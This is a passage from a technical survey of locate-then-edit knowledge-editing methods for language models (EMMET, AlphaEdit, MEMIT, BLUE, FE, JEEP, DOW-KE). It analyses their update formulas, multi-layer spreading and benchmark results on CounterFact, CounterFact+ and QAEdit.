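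### EMMET's exact constraint for a batch

Gupta and colleagues call the two demands on the new matrix "preservation" and "memorisation". EMMET keeps ROME's exact constraint on memorisation but applies it to a whole batch of edits.

The derivation repeats ROME's, with one Lagrange multiplier for each fact. The condition on the derivative becomes

(Ŵ − W₀)C = ΛK_Eᵀ

where Λ is now a matrix with one column per fact. Requiring ŴK_E = V_E fixes it, and the update is

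Δ = R(K_EᵀC⁻¹K_E)⁻¹K_EᵀC⁻¹

With a single fact, the matrix in the middle is just the number k*ᵀC⁻¹k* and the formula is ROME's.

That middle matrix has one row and one column per edit, and it causes problems when two subjects have similar keys. Suppose the two-dimensional example also includes a second fact with the key (1, 0.9), whose output should stay the same. The only change that satisfies both constraints exactly is [[−9, 10], [0, 0]], which raises the squared damage to the old keys from 0.8 to 424.

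With the same C, MEMIT's formula limits the damage to the old outputs to 0.11, but the edit largely fails to separate the two subjects. Instead of shifting the first key by 1 and the second by 0, it shifts them by 0.38 and 0.35.

Gupta and colleagues met the milder form of this problem in practice. The middle matrix always had an inverse, but the inverse was often unstable, meaning that small numerical errors grew large. They added α = 0.1 to each entry on the matrix's diagonal, choosing this value by testing several batch sizes.

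This small repair undoes the exactness. A standard matrix identity gives

R(K_EᵀC⁻¹K_E + αI)⁻¹K_EᵀC⁻¹ = RK_Eᵀ(αC + K_EK_Eᵀ)⁻¹

and the right-hand side is MEMIT's update with αC in place of C₀. EMMET as they ran it is therefore MEMIT with a tenth of the preservation weight, provided that their code follows the formula. For the single fact in the worked example, it would write 93 per cent of the change where MEMIT writes 56.

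The identity accounts for several of their results. When Gupta and colleagues varied the preservation weight, EMMET and MEMIT reached the same best score on every model, but EMMET needed a larger weight. They attribute this to EMMET's stronger constraint. But if the constraint were exact, the weight would cancel, as it does in ROME, and changing it would have no effect. The results are consistent with EMMET and MEMIT being the same formula with different weights.

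It also changes what we can conclude from their test of model damage. They had suspected that MEMIT harms a model's general abilities because it fits new facts only approximately, and they hoped that an equality constraint would do less harm. After updates of 256 facts on Llama-2-7B, MEMIT and the equality-constrained method damaged performance about equally on four language tasks, including sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection. Their explanation is that the key is an average over several contexts, so fitting it exactly has no benefit.

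That may be true, but the comparison was between a weaker and a stronger penalty and did not include a constraint. The two-key example also gives little reason to expect an exact constraint to disturb the old outputs less. The constraint applies only to the new facts, and where their keys overlap, fitting them exactly disturbs the old outputs more.

### AlphaEdit's projection

In AlphaEdit, Fang and colleagues replace the penalty on changes to old outputs with a strict constraint, allowing only weight changes that leave those outputs unchanged.

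A matrix P can enforce this if it removes from any vector the part that lies in directions the old keys use. Then PK₀ = 0, and for any change Δ

(W₀ + ΔP)K₀ = W₀K₀

The old outputs stay exactly the same, however large Δ is. The directions that survive the projection form the null space of K₀.

Fang and colleagues find the directions in which the old keys have no component by splitting K₀K₀ᵀ into its eigenvectors, which are at right angles to one another. Each eigenvalue measures how large the old keys' components are along its eigenvector, so the directions they need are those with an eigenvalue of zero. Collecting these directions as the columns of a matrix Û gives P = ÛÛᵀ. The calculation depends only on ordinary text, so it needs doing once per model.

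The update for a first batch then minimises

‖(W₀ + ΔP)K_E − V_E‖² + ‖ΔP‖²

where the second term keeps the weight change from growing without limit. When earlier batches exist, a third term protects their keys as well. Without earlier edits, the change that AlphaEdit adds to the weights is

RK_EᵀP(K_EK_EᵀP + I)⁻¹

For one fact, this writes a fraction q/(1 + q) of the wanted change. The expression is the same as in MEMIT, except that q is now the squared length of Pk. Only the part of the Space Needle's key that lies in unused directions can carry the edit, so a fact whose key has no such part can't be edited.

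MEMIT and AlphaEdit differ in how they penalise changes along each direction. MEMIT's penalty is λ_C times the direction's eigenvalue, so changes along heavily used directions are strongly penalised but still possible. AlphaEdit rules out changes along those directions completely and applies the same small penalty to all the others.

In theory this is a guarantee, but real keys leave hardly any direction strictly unused. ROME's formula requires C to be invertible, so none of its eigenvalues can be zero, and on GPT-J a sample of about 32,000 keys was enough for MEMIT and EMMET to work normally. The projection onto the exact null space of an invertible matrix is zero, so AlphaEdit could not change anything.

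Fang and colleagues therefore treat every eigenvalue below 0.01 as zero. If they apply this cut-off to the average over keys, as seems likely, the mean squared shift in old outputs can be up to a hundredth of the squared size of the weight change. This strongly limits the damage but still allows some, and larger weight changes allow more.

The approximation can increase the damage, as the worked example shows. The eigenvalues there are 4 and 1, so there is no null space. If a generous cut-off still counted the second direction as unused, writing the full edit in that direction would give [[0, 1], [0, 0]] and squared damage of 1, more than ROME's 0.8. All of that damage would fall on the rare key, because keeping the edit out of the common direction leaves the four common keys unaffected.

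A similar limit may explain why AlphaEdit doesn't preserve neighbouring facts as well as the word "guarantee" suggests. Fang and colleagues report a neighbourhood score of 67.9 after 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 8B, compared with 51.6 for MEMIT and 89.5 for the unedited model. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated the experiment with the released code and got 69.0, so the drop from the unedited model isn't limited to one run.

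The guarantee covers only the keys in the Wikipedia sample, and only up to the cut-off. A neighbour's key may lie partly in directions that are rare in the sample, and AlphaEdit can change the weights along those directions. This would fit Park and colleagues' finding that most of AlphaEdit's effect on neighbours came through directions that subjects' keys share. If those directions are common among names but rare in running text, the projection would still allow edits along them.

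Suresh and Hariharan also point out that the projection protects a fact only if the sampled keys represent it, so an error about which token or module holds the fact also causes an error in what the method preserves. They add that the projection relies on a snapshot of the model taken before any editing.

ROME and MEMIT both explicitly penalise changes to old outputs, through C, so describing preservation in these methods as merely a by-product of the optimisation goes too far. AlphaEdit builds its projection from the same statistic. All three methods therefore give little protection to directions that matter to the model but seldom occur in Wikipedia text.

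## Spreading one edit over several layers

Meng and colleagues designed MEMIT so that each critical layer (3 to 8 in GPT-J) contributes about the same share of an edit. Later measurements show that the lower layers contribute much less than an equal share, and several newer methods no longer divide edits equally.

### Why MEMIT divides the change

Each MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so any MLP up to the highest critical layer can supply part of the vector that makes the model say the Space Needle is in Paris.

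Meng and colleagues justify using several layers by citing earlier work by Zhu and colleagues, who found that smaller weight changes made edits more robust. The formulas for a single matrix also suggest that smaller changes are better, since a requested change one-sixth the size does only 1/36 of the damage to a layer's ordinary outputs. Over six similar layers, the total damage is one-sixth of that from one large change.

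This calculation overstates the benefit of spreading the edit, because the side effects add up in the residual stream. The edits to all the layers shift the outputs they disturb in roughly the same direction. If another Seattle tower's key overlaps with the Space Needle's equally in all six layers, the tower's state at layer 8 moves about as far as it would after one large edit to a single layer. Spreading the edit protects the other tower only to the extent that the two keys are similar in some layers and different in others.

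Spreading the edit also helps because MEMIT's least-squares update usually makes only part of the requested change, and later layers can make up some of the shortfall.

### The algorithm in order

For a batch of facts, the program works as follows.

1. It finds a target state z for every fact at the highest critical layer, L, using the unedited model.
2. It starts at the lowest critical layer. It runs the model in its current form and records each fact's key at this layer and its state at layer L.
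3. It subtracts the current state from the target to get the remaining gap, and requests a fraction of that gap from this layer.
4. It applies the batch update formula to the layer's MLP output matrix.
5. It moves up one layer and repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has edited layer L.

The request at layer l is

r = (z − h(L)) / (L − l + 1)

The denominator is the number of layers left to edit, including the current one. On GPT-J it falls from 6 at layer 3 to 1 at layer 8, so the edit at layer 8 has to supply all of the remaining change.

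The program edits the layers from lowest to highest because a change at layer 3 alters the inputs of every layer above it. If it edited layer 8 first, the later edits to lower layers would change the key that the layer 8 edit was computed for. It also measures the remaining gap again at each layer. If it measured the gap only once, the six layers would be assigned 1/6, 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and all of the original gap, which add up to 2.45 times the change needed.

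If every layer writes its full request, each supplies one-sixth of the change. The next table compares this with a case where each layer writes only 80 per cent of its request. All figures except the requests are percentages of the original gap.

| GPT-J layer | Request, as a fraction of the remaining gap | Supplied, full writes | Supplied, 80% writes | Gap left, 80% writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
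| 3 | 1/6 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 86.7 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 16.7 | 13.9 | 72.8 |
| 5 | 1/4 | 16.7 | 14.6 | 58.2 |
| 6 | 1/3 | 16.7 | 15.5 | 42.7 |
| 7 | 1/2 | 16.7 | 17.1 | 25.6 |
| 8 | All | 16.7 | 20.5 | 5.1 |

The higher layers contribute more of the change because they also make up the shortfall left by the layers below. About 5 per cent of the gap remains at the end, compared with 20 per cent if layer 8 had made the whole change alone.

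In general, if each of n layers writes a share s of its request, the fraction left over is

(1 − s)(1 − s/2)(1 − s/3) … (1 − s/n)

Each extra layer multiplies the remaining gap by a number closer to 1, so the benefit shrinks quickly. At 80 per cent, going from six layers to twelve would only reduce the gap from 5.1 to 3.0 per cent.

These figures don't include effects between layers. They are calculated as if whatever layer 3 adds reaches layer 8 unchanged, but the addition changes the inputs to the attention and MLPs in between, so their outputs change too.

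### Tests of the number and kind of layers

Meng and colleagues compared edits to five sets of MLP layers in GPT-J. Four sets were in the region where causal tracing had shown strong effects, and one consisted of late layers with weak effects. Sets with more layers scored higher on efficacy, generalisation and specificity. Editing the late layers did considerably worse, as did editing attention modules in either early or late layers.

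A stronger write alone wouldn't explain why all three scores rose, because writing more of each edit should raise efficacy but lower specificity by disturbing facts about other subjects.

However, the test doesn't separate the number of layers from their position. A larger set includes layers that a smaller one leaves out, and one of those might be an especially good place to edit. More layers also mean more attempts to close the gap.

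Gupta and colleagues found that the benefit of spreading an edit depends on the batch size. For single facts, editing one layer worked as well as editing several. MEMIT confined to one layer still worked for batches of up to 1,024 facts on GPT-2 XL and 4,096 on GPT-J, and spreading the change helped with larger batches on both models. On Llama-2-7B, editing one layer worked only for batches of up to 256 facts, and using several layers didn't improve the results for larger batches. They took all their settings from earlier work, so a better choice of layers might change the result for Llama-2.

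A newer comparison more clearly favours editing several layers. In *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted 2,000 CounterFact edits into Llama-3-8B-Instruct in one batch. MEMIT reached an efficacy of 97.4 when it edited layers 4 to 8, and 76.2 when it edited only layer 8. The corresponding paraphrase scores were 78.7 and 48.3.

But layer 8 may be a poor choice for a single-layer edit. Yoon and colleagues found that single edits to Llama-3-8B worked best at layer 1. A fairer comparison would use the best single layer for a batch of this size. Another useful test would update that layer five times, measuring the gap again before each update. If this worked as well as MEMIT, the advantage would come from repeating the write, not from using different layers.

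### How much of the change arrives

In *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that the parts of an edit that equal division assigns to lower layers are the wrong changes for those layers. For 200 CounterFact facts, they added each layer's assigned part to its MLP output, without changing any weights, and measured how much the probability of the new object rose.

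The rise was close to 1 at the last critical layer. It was below 0.7 at all other layers, and below 0.1 at the first critical layer of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3. Running a separate search at each layer instead produced vectors that gave a rise close to 1 at every layer.

The comparison is uneven because it measures one-fifth of a change against a complete one at the first critical layer of Llama 3. MEMIT doesn't rely on any fifth working by itself, so the low scores don't show that the five parts fail together.

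Li and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the error in the weights at layer l:

(‖R* − R_L‖ + (L − l)‖R_L‖) ‖Q‖

Here R* is the change found by a separate search at layer l, R_L is the change found at the last layer, and Q is the rest of the update formula. The bound grows with the distance L − l, although the paper acknowledges that a growing bound doesn't prove a growing error. Much of the growth comes from the last line of the proof. The line before it has (L − l)/(L − l + 1) in place of L − l, and this factor is always below 1. At the first of five layers the factor is 0.8, but the published bound uses 4. The first term grows with distance in the paper's measurements, so the argument still has some support, but the bound overstates the effect of distance.

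Liu and colleagues measured the gap after each weight change in their 2,000-edit experiment. The next table shows the percentage of the original gap that remained at layer 8. In the undivided version, the target for each layer's edit was the whole remaining gap. The second column is a calculation based on an edit to layer 8 alone, which closed 45 per cent of the gap.

| Last layer edited | MEMIT, if every layer wrote 45% and nothing distorted it | MEMIT, measured | Undivided, measured |
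|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91 | 96 | 119 |
| 5 | 81 | 91 | 90 |
| 6 | 69 | 83 | 74 |
| 7 | 53 | 69 | 56 |
| 8 | 29 | 36 | 23 |

Layers 4 and 5 together closed only 9 per cent of the gap instead of the intended 40. Layer 8 alone closed 33 per cent, nearly as much as the last two layers together would in the 80 per cent example. The layers' shares in this model are therefore far from the even division in MEMIT's formula.

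One reason is that the change shifts direction as it passes through later layers. Liu and colleagues compared the direction of the change made at each layer with the direction of its effect at layer 8. The cosine similarity was 0.72 for layer 7 and only 0.34 for layer 4. With a cosine of 0.34, even the best step size leaves 94 per cent of the gap, because the smallest fraction that can remain is the sine of the angle. MEMIT's step at layer 4 left 96 per cent, so a different step size could hardly have done better. The undivided version took a much larger step in the same poor direction and moved the state further from its target.

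Yet distortion adds only about seven points to the final gap. Partial writing and equal division would by themselves leave a gap of 29 per cent if every layer wrote as large a share as layer 8.

### Giving each layer its own target

Li and colleagues' remedy, BLUE (Boundary Layer Update), edits only the first and last critical layers and runs a separate search at each.

They based this on an experiment that ran a separate search at each critical layer, from lowest to highest, and stopped each search once the loss fell below 0.05. On GPT-J, the search took an average of 10.5 steps at layer 3, 1.7 at layer 4 and almost none at higher layers. On Llama 3, it took 25.0 steps at layer 4, 11.1 at layer 5 and 0.6 at layer 6. Two layers were evidently enough to insert the fact, but these were the two lowest, whereas BLUE edits the lowest and the highest. A later test with 3,000 edits on Llama 3 supports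 that choice better, because layers 4 and 8 were the best pair for all four methods that Li and colleagues tried.

The table shows their results for 10,000 CounterFact edits in one batch. The overall scores are harmonic means calculated from the other three columns.

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | MEMIT | 93.5 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 83.2 |
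| Llama 3, 8B | MEMIT with BLUE | 99.3 | 93.8 | 79.3 | 90.0 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.7 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 85.4 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT with BLUE | 99.6 | 97.4 | 64.9 | 84.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 79.6 | 65.9 | 70.0 | 71.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT with BLUE | 87.5 | 78.1 | 65.4 | 75.9 |

BLUE made the edits generalise better but damaged neighbouring facts on all three models. Lowering λ_C has much the same effect. Li and colleagues kept MEMIT's original settings, so we can't tell how much of the improvement they could have got by retuning λ_C.

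The gains were larger when they inserted 2,000 facts in successive batches of 100. On Llama 3, MEMIT's efficacy rose from 65.7 to 99.6 with BLUE, and its neighbourhood score rose from 51.6 to 83.8. However, they copied the scores without BLUE from Fang and colleagues rather than rerunning MEMIT. On Llama-2-13B, where they edited layers 30 to 34 of 40, BLUE barely changed MEMIT's results.

Liu and colleagues say that BLUE doubles the computation needed to find targets, but Li and colleagues measured shorter editing times with BLUE in nearly every case. They timed edits made one at a time. Each of these edits needs a new matrix inverse for every edited layer, and BLUE edits fewer layers, so it computes fewer inverses. In a large batch, one inverse per layer is enough for thousands of facts, so the extra searches for targets should take up a larger share of the editing time.

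Liu and colleagues propose an alternative that needs less computation, called FE (forward propagation edit). It searches for a target at the first critical layer instead of the last. It then runs the model forward from that target and records the resulting states at the higher layers, which become the targets for those layers. As a result, no layer is edited towards a change designed for a different one.

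With FE, the gap at layer 8 fell to 37 per cent after the first layer's edit, then to 15, 8, 5 and 3 per cent. The table gives the scores from the same experiment. "Exact answer" is the share of edits for which the model generates the new object itself. The last column shows how often the model's top prediction on other prompts stayed the same.

| Method | Layers edited | Efficacy | Exact answer | Paraphrase | Other predictions unchanged |
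|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT on one layer | 8 | 76.2 | 59.7 | 48.3 | 80.5 |
| MEMIT | 4 to 8 | 97.4 | 94.3 | 78.7 | 77.5 |
| MEMIT with BLUE | 4 and 8 | 98.4 | 96.9 | 90.0 | 81.0 |
| MEMIT with FE | 4 to 8 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 93.0 | 82.7 |

FE did best on every measure here, even though it makes most of the change in one layer, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation. Concentrating the change didn't cause more damage, which counts against the original reason for dividing it equally. The first critical layer may need a smaller change than the last because the residual stream usually has a smaller norm there.

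### JEEP's two regions

The methods so far all stay within MEMIT's range of layers. JEEP, by Shi and colleagues, also edits a second, higher range. After its joint search for the two targets, it changes the low layers and then the high ones, working upwards within each range as MEMIT does. It limits changes in the high layers to a smaller fraction of the residual stream's length, because changes there affect the output more strongly.

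In the low layers, JEEP follows PMET and divides the gap by the square root of the number of layers left. The first of six layers then has to supply 41 per cent of the gap, instead of the 17 per cent it would supply if the gap were divided by the number of layers left. If each layer achieved 80 per cent of its assigned share, about 1 per cent of the gap would remain after the last layer, instead of 5 per cent.

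Shi and colleagues tested the parts of the method with 10,000 CounterFact edits on LLaMA-7B.

| Version | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full JEEP | 99.8 | 85.4 | 75.7 | 85.9 |
| Low layers only | 98.4 | 80.6 | 76.3 | 84.1 |
| High layers only | 89.8 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 66.3 |
| Joint search, but only low layers edited | 95.4 | 77.5 | 75.4 | 81.9 |
| Joint search, but only high layers edited | 36.5 | 24.1 | 81.5 | 40.0 |
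| Separate search for each range | 98.2 | 83.3 | 72.5 | 83.3 |
| Equal division in the low layers | 98.8 | 84.0 | 76.3 | 85.4 |
| Attention edited in the high layers | 99.0 | 86.6 | 73.8 | 85.2 |

The low layers account for most of the overall score, and adding the high ones raises it by 1.8 points. The scores for "low layers only" are identical to those Shi and colleagues report for MEMIT, so that version probably divides the gap equally, as MEMIT does. If so, the high layers account for 1.3 points of the gain and the square-root rule for 0.5.

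This gain requires a joint search over both ranges of layers. When each range had its own search, editing both gave a lower overall score than editing the low layers alone. Searching jointly but writing only one of the two changes is worse still, because the changes work together and one alone leaves the edit incomplete.

Editing attention in the high layers lowered performance by less than a point and gave the best paraphrase score. Editing attention did much worse in MEMIT's ablation, but those edits were at the subject's name, while JEEP's high-layer edits are at the prompt's final token. MEMIT's result therefore doesn't rule out editing attention.

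### DOW-KE and direct optimisation of the weights

BLUE, FE and JEEP change the targets but still use a least-squares formula to write them. *DOW-KE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the least-squares step is the real problem, because the search for targets never tests the final weights.

With AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B, 33 per cent of the gap remained after editing layers 4 to 8, close to the 36 per cent for MEMIT. The gap shrank as the number of edited layers rose from one to two, three and five, but it never closed. At each layer, the update wrote only about half of the requested change, and using FE's targets didn't change this.

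That result is consistent with the 3 per cent that Liu and colleagues report for FE. If each of five layers is edited to close the whole remaining gap but closes only half of it, the gap halves five times, which leaves 3 per cent. FE's targets allow every layer to be edited towards its full target without disrupting the others, though they don't make any single write more complete.

DOW-KE removes the target state. Chen and colleagues start from the fact that the update at each layer is a product of two matrices:

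Δ = RB

B is computed from the keys and the preservation statistics, and determines which inputs the weight change affects. R has one column per fact, containing what the layer should add for that fact. In MEMIT, those columns are fractions of the gap. DOW-KE keeps B fixed but replaces R with a trainable matrix A at every edited layer. The program runs the model with all the weight changes in place, calculates the loss on the new objects and the KL term, and adjusts every A by gradient descent.

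The KL term therefore applies to the edited weights, unlike in ROME and MEMIT. Partial writes and distortion between layers also affect the loss, so the search can correct for them. DOW-KE also restricts the changes to directions that ordinary keys and outputs use little, and it prevents the search from using tokens before the subject's name to shape the edit.

Chen and colleagues inserted 2,000 CounterFact facts in 20 batches. They ran FE themselves and took the MEMIT, AlphaEdit and BLUE scores from earlier papers. The table gives overall scores.

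| Model | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | AlphaEdit with BLUE | FE | DOW-KE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 59.9 | 84.6 | 89.3 | 85.0 | 90.8 |
| GPT-J | 82.6 | 89.2 | 89.3 | 80.7 | 90.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 77.4 | 83.9 | 89.5 | 78.0 | 87.7 |

DOW-KE also had the highest overall score on zsRE for all three models. On CounterFact, it beat BLUE by less than two points on Llama 3 and GPT-J, while BLUE scored higher on GPT-2 XL. FE had an advantage in a single batch but not in this test.

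An ablation on Llama 3 gives better evidence for direct optimisation than the overall scores do. Chen and colleagues adjusted the size of the weight changes until the neighbourhood score (77.9) nearly matched AlphaEdit's (77.6). The paraphrase score was then 95.6 with direct optimisation and 90.1 without it. Optimising within the preservation constraint, rather than without the constraint, raised the neighbourhood score to 80.2 at about the same paraphrase score.

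They also tried simply multiplying AlphaEdit's finished update by a constant. Larger multipliers improved efficacy and performance on paraphrases but hurt performance on neighbouring subjects, and a multiplier of 0.9, which slightly shrinks the update, gave the best overall score. So leaving part of the gap open isn't necessarily a fault, given how high the search pushes the new object's probability.

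In direct optimisation, the search determines how much each layer contributes to the edit, but Chen and colleagues say they did not test this split separately. All the DOW-KE results come from edits to five or six layers, so it is still unknown whether one layer would be enough when the search optimises the weights directly.

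## How well the edits work on single facts and on thousands

ROME scores well on CounterFact when editing single facts, and MEMIT does so when editing up to 10,000 at once. Both do considerably worse on stricter tests that require the edited model to write out its answers, draw conclusions from the new fact, or keep that fact out of unrelated sentences.

### Single facts

Meng and colleagues tested single ROME edits on 7,500 CounterFact records with GPT-2 XL and 2,000 with GPT-J.

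| Model | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J | Unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
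| GPT-J | Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
| GPT-J | Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| GPT-J | MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

Almost any method can make the model prefer the new object on the edit prompt. ROME was the only one that also handled both paraphrases and neighbours well, though its edits lowered the neighbour score by 2.7 points in GPT-2 XL and 4.1 in GPT-J. Ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J also worked on paraphrases, but it made the model prefer the new object for almost 90 per cent of the neighbours too. Knowledge Neurons, which edits individual neurons, barely worked, with an efficacy of 28.7 on GPT-2 XL.

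The generated texts show the same differences. After the edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL with ROME described him as a physician in response to several differently worded prompts. With constrained fine-tuning, the model wrote that he developed vaccines in one passage and that he discovered radium in another. Ordinary fine-tuning also changed the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, to the study of the human mind. With ROME, the model still placed Millikan in astronomy, the same mistake it made before the edit.

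After ROME changed Curie's field to medicine, the model also wrote that Curie invented the first vaccine, which doesn't follow from a career in medicine. Meng and colleagues warn that edited models guess plausible new facts without evidence. Some of these guesses conflict with the edit. After ROME edited GPT-J to make the musician Garth Knox a native of Frankfurt, the model wrote that his parents came from Frankfurt but that he was born and raised in Hanover. The researchers counted this as a case where ROME worked well.

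### The human evaluation

Fifteen unpaid volunteers compared passages about 50 false facts, with three people assigned to each fact. For each fact, they read three passages in shuffled order: one from unedited GPT-2 XL, one from the model after constrained fine-tuning and one from the model after ROME. They picked the passages that were most and least consistent with the new fact, and those that were most and least fluent.

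The raters were 1.8 times more likely to find ROME's text the more consistent of the two edited versions, and 1.3 times less likely to find it the more fluent. If these ratios are odds, the raters chose ROME's text in about 64 per cent of the comparisons on consistency and about 43 per cent of those on fluency. With 150 judgements, a 57 to 43 split on fluency could plausibly be due to chance.

Constrained fine-tuning also has an unfair advantage in fluency, because a model whose output doesn't reflect the edit can write as fluently as before. In one example, the edit inserted the false fact that Tirana's twin city is Shanghai. When prompted about the language spoken in the twin city, the fine-tuned model wrote about the country's first president and the city's Albanian families, and all three judges found this passage the most fluent. ROME's text was about China but switched abruptly to financial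 news, and all three judges found it the most consistent.

In one case, ROME changed the ice hockey player Marián Hossa's sport to baseball. The edited model then wrote a passage in which Hossa regretted his lack of a good fastball, and all three judges preferred it for both consistency and fluency.

### Ten thousand facts

In the larger test, Meng and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J. MEMIT applied them in one batch, while ROME had to apply them one at a time.

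| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 | 622.4 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 | 619.9 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 67.6 | 293.9 |
| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 589.6 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 23.1 | 618.4 |

The model edited with ROME is useless, even though its overall score of 50.3 is higher than the unedited model's 22.4. Its three component scores are all about 50, which is what it would get by guessing between two objects. On zsRE, where guessing doesn't help, GPT-J answered 27.0 per cent of the unrelated questions correctly before editing and 0.9 per cent after 10,000 ROME edits. MEMIT kept that figure at 26.6 and scored 96.7 on efficacy and 89.7 on paraphrases.

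MEMIT's score on CounterFact's neighbour prompts fell by about ten points, more than twice the drop from a single ROME edit. It did slightly worse on GPT-NeoX, scoring 97.2 for efficacy, 82.2 for paraphrases and 70.8 for neighbours, down from 81.6 before editing.

The scores behind these averages vary with the kind of fact. Meng and colleagues scored 27 relations separately, with 300 edits each, and every method they compared had trouble changing the sport an athlete plays. When they mixed two relations in a batch of up to 700 facts, the score was roughly the average of the two relations' separate scores, so mixing had little effect.

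With only a few edits, ROME generalised slightly better than MEMIT, probably because ROME's exact constraint makes the full edit, while MEMIT's compromise makes a slightly weaker one. The difference matters most on paraphrases, where the new object's lead over the old one is narrower, so a slightly weaker edit can reverse it. Exactness may not explain the whole gap, since Gupta and colleagues found almost no gap on GPT-J when both methods edited a single layer.

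### Neighbours in the same text as the edit

CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts never mention the edited subject. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, added the edited statement to the start of each prompt. For example, if an edit makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, the prompt first states this and then asks for Montesquieu's native language. They called this test CounterFact+ and used it on single edits to three models, two of which appear below.

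| Model | Method | Ordinary neighbourhood score | Score with the edited statement first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Unedited | 78 | 52 |
| GPT-2 XL | Constrained fine-tuning | 71 | 38 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 76 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77 | 32 |
| GPT-J | Unedited | 83 | 63 |
| GPT-J | Constrained fine-tuning | 79 | 54 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 79 | 33 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

The unedited models also do worse, because a preceding false statement about English makes "English" a more likely answer, so the fair comparison is within the last column. On GPT-J, ROME lowers the score in that column by 30 points and MEMIT by 23, compared with only 4 and 1 on the ordinary score.

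Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call such edits "loud facts". After ROME edited the smaller GPT-2 Medium to place the Louvre in Rome, merely mentioning the museum led the model to say that Obama was born in Rome and made related words such as "Vatican" more likely.

This leak probably has a different cause from the overlap between keys. When the text mentions the Louvre, the edited matrix produces the full target vector at that name, and attention can carry "Rome" from there to any later sentence. The covariance term can't prevent this because it protects the outputs for other keys, and here the edited key is present. The KL term constrains only one prediction about the edited subject. A weaker target vector might help, which would be another reason to end the search before the new object reaches 95 per cent probability.

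Constrained fine-tuning did best in this test, but it also fails on half of the paraphrases, so it has less to leak.

The researchers also measured how far each edit moved the whole next-word distribution. With the edited statement first, the KL divergence on GPT-J was 0.000018 for ROME and 0.0000099 for MEMIT, about five and eleven times their respective values for ordinary neighbourhood prompts. These figures are too small to be totals in nats, because on the same prompts ROME moved the average gap between the true and the new object from 11 points in favour of the true one to 12 in favour of the new one. The code probably averaged over the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens instead of summing, in which case the totals would be about 0.9 and 0.5 nats.

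### When the model has to write the answer

CounterFact's main scores compare the probabilities of two objects and never require the model to produce either. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested edits the way people test question-answering systems. Their dataset, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from three existing collections, and they edited each model only on questions it had got wrong. For ROME, they used R-ROME, a later version that computes the key the same way throughout the formula.

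They then used 3,000 of these questions with Llama-3-8b to trace which parts of the usual editing test overstate a method's success. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the figures are success rates in per cent for single edits.

| Test conditions | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Task instructions precede the question | 93.0 | 90.7 |
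| The model continues from its own words | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| A language model judges the whole answer | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| The model decides where to stop | 55.6 | 52.9 |

The third row removes a practice called teacher forcing. If the right answer is "Horacio Coppola", the usual test supplies "Horacio" before it checks the next word, even when the model would have begun with another name. The fourth row removes partial credit for answers with only some tokens right.

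Scores fall most when the model generates text until it stops on its own. The usual test cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer, so it misses anything the model would add after that. One edited model kept repeating Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name, and another correctly answered 1 April but then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd".

Some of this rambling may not come from the edits. Llama-3-8b hasn't been trained, as chat models are, to answer and stop, and the comparison includes no questions that the unedited model could already answer. The last row is therefore a better measure of how useful the edited model is than of how well the edit worked.

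The size of the drop is also uncertain. The main experiment used all 10,467 questions that Llama-3-8b had got wrong, under conditions that should match those in the last row. ROME scored 69.1 per cent and MEMIT 64.9 per cent. On rephrased questions, they scored 57.0 and 56.6 per cent. The study's headline success rate of 38.5 per cent is lower because it averages six methods on Llama-2-7b-chat, including one that scored 1.2 per cent. ROME and MEMIT scored 58.5 and 55.2 per cent on that model.

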